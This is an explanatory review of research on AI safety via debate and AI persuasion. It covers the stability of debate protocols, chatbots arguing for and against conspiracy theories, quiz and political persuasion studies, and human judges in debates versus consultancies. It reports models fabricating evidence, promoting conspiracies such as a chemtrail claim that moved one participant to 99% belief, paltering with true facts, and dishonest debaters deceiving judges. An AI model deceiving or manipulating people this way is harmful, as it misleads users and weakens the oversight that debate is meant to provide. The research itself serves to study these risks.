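In the example of the 99 papers, about a quarter of the 66 favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. An argument whose ten parts must all be right has a ρ of 10.

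The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she breaks a claim into parts. With a ρ of 4 and three divisions, that is 1/256. Bob can't prevent this by lying, because he eventually has to give an accurate estimate, which contradicts his earlier ones, or face the judge with an inaccurate one. The stakes have grown by then, so Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

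If Alice gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that reduces her average earnings roughly in proportion to how often she is wrong, and this protection doesn't require stability. If she is right but has only an unstable argument, she will usually lose, because the rules provide no way to distinguish her argument from a false one.

The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the others, which caused an error in the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in a revision of July 2026, which uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had also announced a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The revision does not include that result and leaves the question of which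 problems have stable arguments to further research.

### Is the original problem solved?

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had asked how to distinguish false arguments from a certain kind of true one. A rule that rejects both is safe, but anyone could already get safety by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, thought the result should matter more to people who hadn't realised that the difficulty was only in accepting true arguments.

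## Does one AI speaker persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods?

On average, an AI speaker apparently doesn't persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods. When researchers have an AI system argue for both true and false conclusions, people who chat with it for a few minutes shift their beliefs about as far toward either. Other factors still favor truth. Some models refuse to argue for falsehoods, people grow wary of a chatbot they catch in a mistake, and they seem more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe.

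These experiments are consultancies, meaning that no opponent answers the speaker. They usually involve an information gap too, because the model cites facts and studies that listeners haven't seen and have little chance to look up before the conversation ends.

### In and out of conspiracy theories

An AI system can talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and participants were nearly as sceptical two months later, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. But the model argued only for the truth, so the experiment doesn't test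 whether it could persuade people of falsehoods as easily.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with 3,996 Americans for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their earlier paper. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory until the participant had sent ten messages or decided to stop, which typically took five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

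In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. Truth's advantage was therefore −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +1. Any advantage for truth in this setting is probably no more than a point.

Leaving the safeguards on made little difference. The standard GPT-4o complied in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to promote a theory, and it shifted people's beliefs nearly as much. One participant began by giving a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and invented evidence for it, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure.

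Costello and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models. The table shows the average shifts for GPT-4o and for the three newer models that usually followed the instruction to promote a theory.

| Model | Points towards the theory | Points away from it | Truth's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
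| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

The newer models were more persuasive on both sides, but truth's average advantage across the three was almost exactly zero. Gemini's +9.2 may be partly due to the 12% of conversations in which it didn't try to promote the theory.

True arguments produced more large changes of belief than false ones, which doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments tended to make many people slightly more suspicious, while true ones led a smaller number to give up the theory almost completely. Some of this difference may be due to where people started on the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can't move up 40 points, and someone who starts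 at 35 can't move down 40. Since the average starting point was 55, more people probably had room for a large move down, towards the truth.

Participants also rated the misleading model more highly. In the first experiment, they judged its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued against a theory was also challenging their judgement. This could matter more outside the study. Participants came from paid online survey panels, so they had a reason to hear the model out, but someone who can leave at any time might stay longer with a chatbot that agrees with them.

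People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political leaning made no reliable difference. Trust in AI therefore seems to make people easier to persuade in general, without helping them tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Are conspiracy theories a fair test?

An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. But they are an unusual kind of falsehood, which could bias the comparison either way.

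Because participants chose theories they found half-believable, the false side always had a claim with some appeal to the listener. The true side usually had to defend an official account that the listener had already heard and not fully accepted. That may be why participants learned less from that side. But official accounts of famous events have a lot of published evidence behind them, and a model can draw on decades of detailed rebuttals. A true claim in an obscure technical field may have no such support.

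Researchers could separate the effect of truth from the effect of defending the official version by repeating the experiment with real conspiracies that most people have never heard of. The AI would then have to defend the strange-sounding story when it argued for the truth.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions are less tied to people's loyalties and suspicions, and researchers can score the answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone. The others discussed each question in a chat window with either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and didn't know which.

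For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The rules barred quiz takers from searching the web, so they could check a claim only against what they already knew. A follow-up experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

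| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

People who talked to Claude gave the right answer 82% of the time when it argued for that answer, and the wrong answer 45% of the time when it argued for that one. This gap doesn't show that truth is more persuasive, because most people would have answered correctly without help. Compared with people working alone, those who talked to Claude were 12.2 points more accurate when it argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one, so truth's advantage was −2.9 points. The advantage was zero for the human persuaders and −9.2 points for DeepSeek.

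This comparison is biased against truth, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. When 70% of answers are already correct, an honest persuader can add at most 30 percentage points, while a dishonest one can take away 70. Comparing odds is one way to correct for this. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. With an honest Claude the figure was 4.7, and with a dishonest Claude it was 1.2. Claude therefore roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when honest and roughly halved them when dishonest, which suggests no advantage for either side. DeepSeek multiplied the odds by about 1.7 when honest and divided them by about 2.2 when dishonest, so falsehood keeps some of its lead with that model.

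Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether arguing for right or wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which statistically accounted for part of its lead. Liu and colleagues treat that finding as tentative because they counted the words without examining how the persuaders used them.

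Truth's persuasive advantage grew as the quiz went on. With each new question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to go along with Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, a drop of roughly 14 points over ten questions. When Claude argued for right answers, the decline was only about 0.5 points per question, too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek's results were similar, but people did not become more resistant to human persuaders.

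The likely reason is that quiz takers knew some of the answers. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were harder to persuade afterwards. They went along with Claude 73% of the time before this happened and 61% after. They had recognised an error and used it to assess claims they couldn't check, as a judge can when a careless speaker gets caught. Listeners have fewer chances to do this in a single conversation about one conspiracy theory. A model that told the truth whenever the listener was likely to know the answer might never get caught.

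### More claims, and more false ones

If people can't judge the accuracy of a model's claims during a conversation, they may respond to how many claims it makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found strong evidence for this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments can't measure truth's advantage, because most political opinions have no ground truth. But the researchers used AI to count and fact-check more than 466,000 of the models' individual claims. On a sample, the AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

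Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same pattern among human experts: those who made more claims were also more persuasive. Limiting how much an AI system could write brought it down to the experts' level. Much of AI's lead therefore seems to come from producing claims faster than a person can type them.

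But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, 78% of them accurate. A listener in the fact-heavy conversations would therefore have heard at least twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

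The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave an explanation in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If a model needs a huge number of facts, he said, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones".

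Some of the same researchers found a similar mix of persuasive facts and errors in a study of elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, a chatbot arguing for the candidate a person liked less moved them by about 10 points out of 100, Science News reports. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, and most of the facts were accurate. But *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai, reports that chatbots for right-leaning candidates made substantially more false claims in all three countries. The models had been explicitly instructed to remain truthful, the commentary notes in a passage quoted by Nature Asia (2025).

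According to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, both studies claim only that inaccurate information tends to become more common as persuasive power increases, not that it persuades better. Rand suggests this could happen because a model that makes more claims runs short of accurate ones. Even so, truth has little advantage when listeners respond mainly to the number of claims, because a dishonest speaker can keep going after an honest one has run out of relevant facts. With no opponent present, the dishonest speaker also doesn't have to worry about being refuted.

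### What happens when the model must tell the truth?

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether a false conclusion is harder to argue for without false claims. They no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. As before, each of the 818 participants talked to a model that argued for or against their theory.

The instruction had little effect on arguments against the theories, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 with the standard model, so truth's advantage rose to +6.4 points. The share of false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, so the model could evidently identify its false claims most of the time.

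Part of the change came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie.

That last figure complicates the idea that only the number of claims matters. Conversations averaged almost as many checkable claims as before (12.0, down from 12.6), yet the case for the theories became weaker. Perhaps Hackenburg and colleagues saw no benefit from false claims because most political positions have plenty of true facts to support them. Someone arguing that the Moon landings were faked has fewer true facts to use, so inventing some helps more. However, the 12.0 covers both sides of the argument, and Costello and colleagues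 hadn't preregistered this experiment, so the point needs further testing.

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief in it rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third. The model picked out suspicious-looking facts, left out their context, or placed true statements side by side so that they suggested something untrue. This is called *paltering*, and a listener who checks each claim separately will miss it because each claim is true.

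GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, behaved as though it had already been told to say only true things. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to make things up, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude moved people further towards the theories than Gemini did, although its share of false claims was less than half as large. This is another sign that making more false claims doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive.

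These results show that developers can give truth an advantage, but not that listeners prefer the truth. The restrictions work by making it harder to argue for the false side. They also depend on the model being right about the facts, since a mistaken model would follow a truth-only instruction and still argue for the wrong answer.

### What people pass on, and what they keep

Truth did much better in what people were willing to share with others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22 points.

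Arguments for the theories had much smaller effects. The share willing to publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points after conversations with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant. It did not clearly change after conversations with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguments against the theories shifted posts about three times as far as arguments for them. The difference remained among people whose own belief hadn't moved in the model's direction.

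Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs might spread less than true ones even when they are equally easy to instil. But nobody published the posts, for ethical reasons, and people who say they would share something may not do so.

How long the effects last is harder to compare. In the 2024 study, most of the movement towards the truth remained after two months. A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained. These results don't establish that true beliefs last longer, because the two studies had different topics, participants and methods. A direct test would instil true and false beliefs in the same way and measure both a month later. Costello and colleagues couldn't do that, because they corrected the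 false beliefs before participants left.

The correction began with a notice telling participants who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started, a better result than most corrections achieve. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft finished at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but their beliefs stayed down, so correction undid the effect of the false arguments but not of the true ones.

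It is the closest these experiments come to giving the speaker an opponent, but the conditions strongly favoured the truth. The second model had read the first one's instructions, so it knew which side had been lying. The researchers vouched for it by telling participants they had probably heard false claims, and the first model had no chance to reply.

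## Do non-expert people pick the true side of a debate?

Non-experts usually pick the true side of a debate when the debaters can quote evidence that neither of them can fake. When they have only the debaters' word for the facts, the true side's advantage is much smaller, and in a 2026 experiment with detective stories it disappeared. Hearing both sides still seems to help. A lone AI speaker moves people about as far towards falsehoods as towards truths, but in two experiments people who heard both sides gave up right answers much less often than people who heard only one.

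### Debates about stories the judge had not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Few people know these stories, but careful readers agree on the answers, which gives researchers a ground truth. A judge who hasn't read the story knows less about it than the debaters do.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong answer to a question about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned ten cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and fifty cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one. The judges, 194 online workers, had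 90 seconds to look through the story.

On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also had the extracts, and 72% when they had the arguments as well. On the other questions too, the extracts helped and the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

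The opposing writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written reply to each argument. They also chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes. With the story and extracts, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise declined to answer. When they also had the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

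In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves, so debate could help only if it improved on what they could find in a quick read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues didn't let the judges read the story. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the debaters' statements and short quotations that the software marked as genuine, but they could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. They started out almost completely undecided.

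Non-experts picked the true answer in 84% of 154 debates, 34 percentage points better than chance. In 96 consultancies, where one consultant argued without an opponent, they were right 74% of the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them in 40% of cases, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human speakers with GPT-4, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could catch its clumsy lies but never felt sure it was being honest. An opponent may therefore add little when the speaker is bad at deception.

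*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. To make it more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second copy of the model predicted a judge would like best. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. People who can read the whole story score about 89% on similar questions.

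Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 versions of AI debaters, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judge accuracy therefore rose with the debaters' skill. But among consultants, choosing more persuasive arguments helped the dishonest ones more, and accuracy fell. The trend comes from AI judges, so it is weaker evidence about people than the 88%.

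### How much did the quotations contribute?

In their experiment, Khan and colleagues used a program that compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. A dishonest debater could still choose misleading passages but couldn't invent any, and the honest debater could respond with the passage that settled the question.

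Debate with this tool raised human accuracy by 28 points, from 60% to 88%. Consultancy, which used the same tool, raised it by 18. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who could check nothing the consultant said would have little reason to do better than an unaided one. By this rough calculation, the quotations probably account for most of those 18 points, although some judges may have caught liars by questioning them. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by another ten points, but the opponent could use quotations too, so the comparison can't show how much of that gain would remain without them.

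More quotations don't necessarily help judges choose correctly. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (an average of 5.8%, against 3.5%), but judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest consultant. Judges who haven't read the story don't know what to ask for, so it helps to have an opponent who has read it and knows what the liar is leaving out.

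Both the honest debaters and the judges could have done better. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to present an important piece of evidence when it was needed. In a quarter of those debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who has never heard of a story has no opinion to give up. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and had them judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim of this kind is that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o with scientific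 sources to cite. (The researchers also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.)

In 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Truth had a 20-point advantage in the debates, but most of that reflects what the judges believed beforehand.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit, 15 points, for people with mainstream views, but that figure compares debate with consultancy. About half of it arose because consultancy lowered these people's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The sceptics did slightly better after consultancy than before it, and the difference between their results after debate and after consultancy could be due to chance.

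Honest consultants raised the share of judges who held the true answer from 62% to 84%, a gain of 22 points. Dishonest consultants raised the share who held the false answer from 39% to 63%, a gain of 23.5. Truth's advantage in the consultancies, calculated from the published counts, was therefore about −1.5 points. This is close to the results from chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories, although the subject, model and people were all different.

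Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. Their 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each question had a true statement and a plausible false one. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. The judges were given no verified quotations and agreed not to look anything up.

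One rule of the experiment probably helped the honest debater, because it made the opponent defend a broader falsehood as well as the original false statement. Without that rule, the dishonest debater would have told a smaller lie. In this debate, the broader falsehood was that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

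Of the study's 507 participants across five experiments, only 92 were in the group whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so the final gap between the groups was smaller than the changes suggest.

The rise in accuracy after the debate, from 41% to 57.6%, was statistically significant, but accuracy would have risen to 50% if people had merely dropped their misconceptions and guessed. With 92 judges, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way, so this group alone doesn't show that truth had an advantage. However, another 232 people read debates of the same kind before taking part in a group discussion. Of all 324 judges, 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it. The margin of error for the larger group is about five points, so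 truth's advantage of about nine points over guessing is unlikely to be luck.

Both experiments tracked who changed their minds. The table shows the percentage of all sessions in which people changed their answer. The figures from Rahman and colleagues are for people with mainstream views.

| Experiment | Set-up | From wrong to right | From right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
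| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |

Debate helped because far fewer people abandoned a right answer than with a consultancy, though it corrected mistakes no more often. A plausible reason people kept their right answers is that someone always defends the truth in a debate, whereas a dishonest consultant argues unopposed. The sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment showed no clear difference of this kind, so the pattern may not hold for everyone.

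### Confidence, voting and discussion

Hearing a single speaker made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy (one speaker) and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so they would have done better to say 50% every time after hearing one speaker.

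Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more likely to be right. Among judges pooled from two of the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the verdicts. Someone using debates to settle questions could therefore act on the confident verdicts and look for more evidence on the rest.

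Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges are better than one. After collecting the data, they sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the after-debate figure to 65%.

These results are about what arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

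3 × 0.59² × 0.41 + 0.59³ ≈ 0.63

Voting doesn't help when most judges are wrong. Groups in which most members started with the broader false belief reached the right verdict only 42% of the time, even after the debate.

Discussing a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike people solving a logic puzzle, people arguing about what an American agency did in the 1970s, with no way to look it up, can't show one another which answer is right.

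Carro and colleagues used AI judges to study how opinions spread within a group. They assembled panels of three or seven, instructed some judges to begin with the true general belief and others with the false one, and had them discuss a debate they had all read. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to give in to the majority, and those defending the truth gave in more often. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

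Mixing different models and giving each a different demographic profile reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of outnumbered judges gave up the right answer, while 27.8% gave up the wrong one. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels was clear with seven judges, but with three judges it could have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, or that the judges instructed to hold false beliefs may have followed that instruction more rigidly. They also changed the models and the demographic profiles at the same time, so it is unclear which change made the mixed panels better.

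### What if one side is better presented?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to how an argument sounds. For each of four short detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the story's facts differently but weren't allowed to invent any. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

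In the unaltered debates, 37 of 72 people (51%) chose the culprit, so truth had practically no advantage. The task made the true side unusually hard to identify, because mystery writers try to cast suspicion on the wrong person, and the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the puzzle website had been most inclined to blame.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side of each debate in one of four ways:

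- They made it longer and added an extra supporting reason.
- They filled it with legal or technical jargon.
- They built it around a logical fallacy, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim.
- They had the debater keep returning to the facts from the opening statement, to exploit *anchoring*, people's tendency to cling to what they hear first.

The true side was rewritten in half of the altered debates and the false side in the other half. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

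The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than a typical rewrite would achieve, because the researchers first screened the rewrites for persuasiveness. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. They regenerated the debates that failed.

In the raw figures, the first speaker won 71% of the unaltered debates and 67% of those in which the first speaker's side had been rewritten. The second speaker won 29% of the unaltered debates and 50% of those in which the second speaker's side had been rewritten. The gain from rewriting seems to have come mainly from helping the side that was otherwise losing, though the unaltered figures are uncertain because they come from only 72 verdicts.

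Rewriting one side didn't lower overall accuracy, which was 52% in the altered debates, because the rewrites helped the true side as often as they hurt it. If both debaters are equally willing and able to use such tricks, verdicts become less reliable without necessarily favouring falsehood, but if only the dishonest debater uses them, they put the true side at a disadvantage.

Speaking order appeared to matter more than presentation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of going first, but their design can't establish that, because each story had only one speaking order. The true side went first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first pair may have been easier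 to solve. But the six AI models did no better on that pair. In the unaltered debates, they were right 5 times out of 12 on the first pair and 8 out of 12 on the second. The researchers would have to run each story in both orders to tell whether speaking order caused the gap.

Judges had trouble noticing the rewriting. They reported biased argument in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. The 30% who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and people who said they knew detective stories well did no better than the others.

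Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference came from one story, about a stolen diamond necklace. The culprit wore pointed heels, which left marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. The story was solved by 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, but by 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, such as who had the opportunity to hide a necklace. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so telling people to look for it wouldn't always help.

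### Why do the results differ so much?

The table puts the main results side by side. The row for Parrish and colleagues is from their second experiment.

| Experiment | What judges could check | Right without debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | The story, for up to five minutes | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Genuine quotations | about 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Genuine quotations | 60% | 88% |
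| Rahman and colleagues | Cited scientific sources | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only their own knowledge | 41% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, unaltered debates | Only their own knowledge | not measured | 51% |

Checkable evidence is the most obvious difference. Judges did best in the two experiments with genuine quotations from a hidden text. With quotations, a judge can settle a debate by comparing a claim with a passage, which takes no expertise. Without them, a judge often has to decide which of two fluent speakers is making things up. In the detective stories, neither debater was supposed to make anything up, so they disagreed about what the facts meant, and a quotation wouldn't have settled that.

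The experiments with quotations also had better judges. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Michael and colleagues' judges were also debaters, and they learned the correct answer after every debate. Carro's and Liu's participants were members of the public who each judged a single debate. Practice may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of quotations. The clearest way to separate the effects of practice and quotations would be to give similar judges the same debates and show the verification marks to only some of the judges.

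Prior beliefs limit how much any debate can achieve, because people with a firm view must give it up before they can follow the evidence as freely as someone who knows nothing about the story. Among the 92 people in Carro's debate experiment, those who started with the false general belief went from 20% right to 44%, a large gain that still left most of them wrong. The rest went from 62% to 70%. Prior beliefs also make final accuracy a poor way to compare experiments. Judges in the COVID-19 debates finished 12 percentage points ahead of Carro's judges, but they had started 22 points ahead.

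Presentation probably matters most when judges have little other evidence. Michael and colleagues analyzed the wrong verdicts in their debates and blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of them, although in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. Those debates included quotations, unlike the detective debates, but nobody has tested whether style matters less when judges have verified quotations by rewriting one side of such a debate.

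Some of the apparent disagreement may also be chance. The 58% from Carro's main group has a margin of error of about ten points, and the 51% from Liu's unaltered debates about twelve, so the two results are compatible. Having only four detective stories is a bigger problem than the number of judges. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so a different set of four could have shown a large advantage or disadvantage for truth.

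## What happens when speakers outclass the judge or are trained to win?

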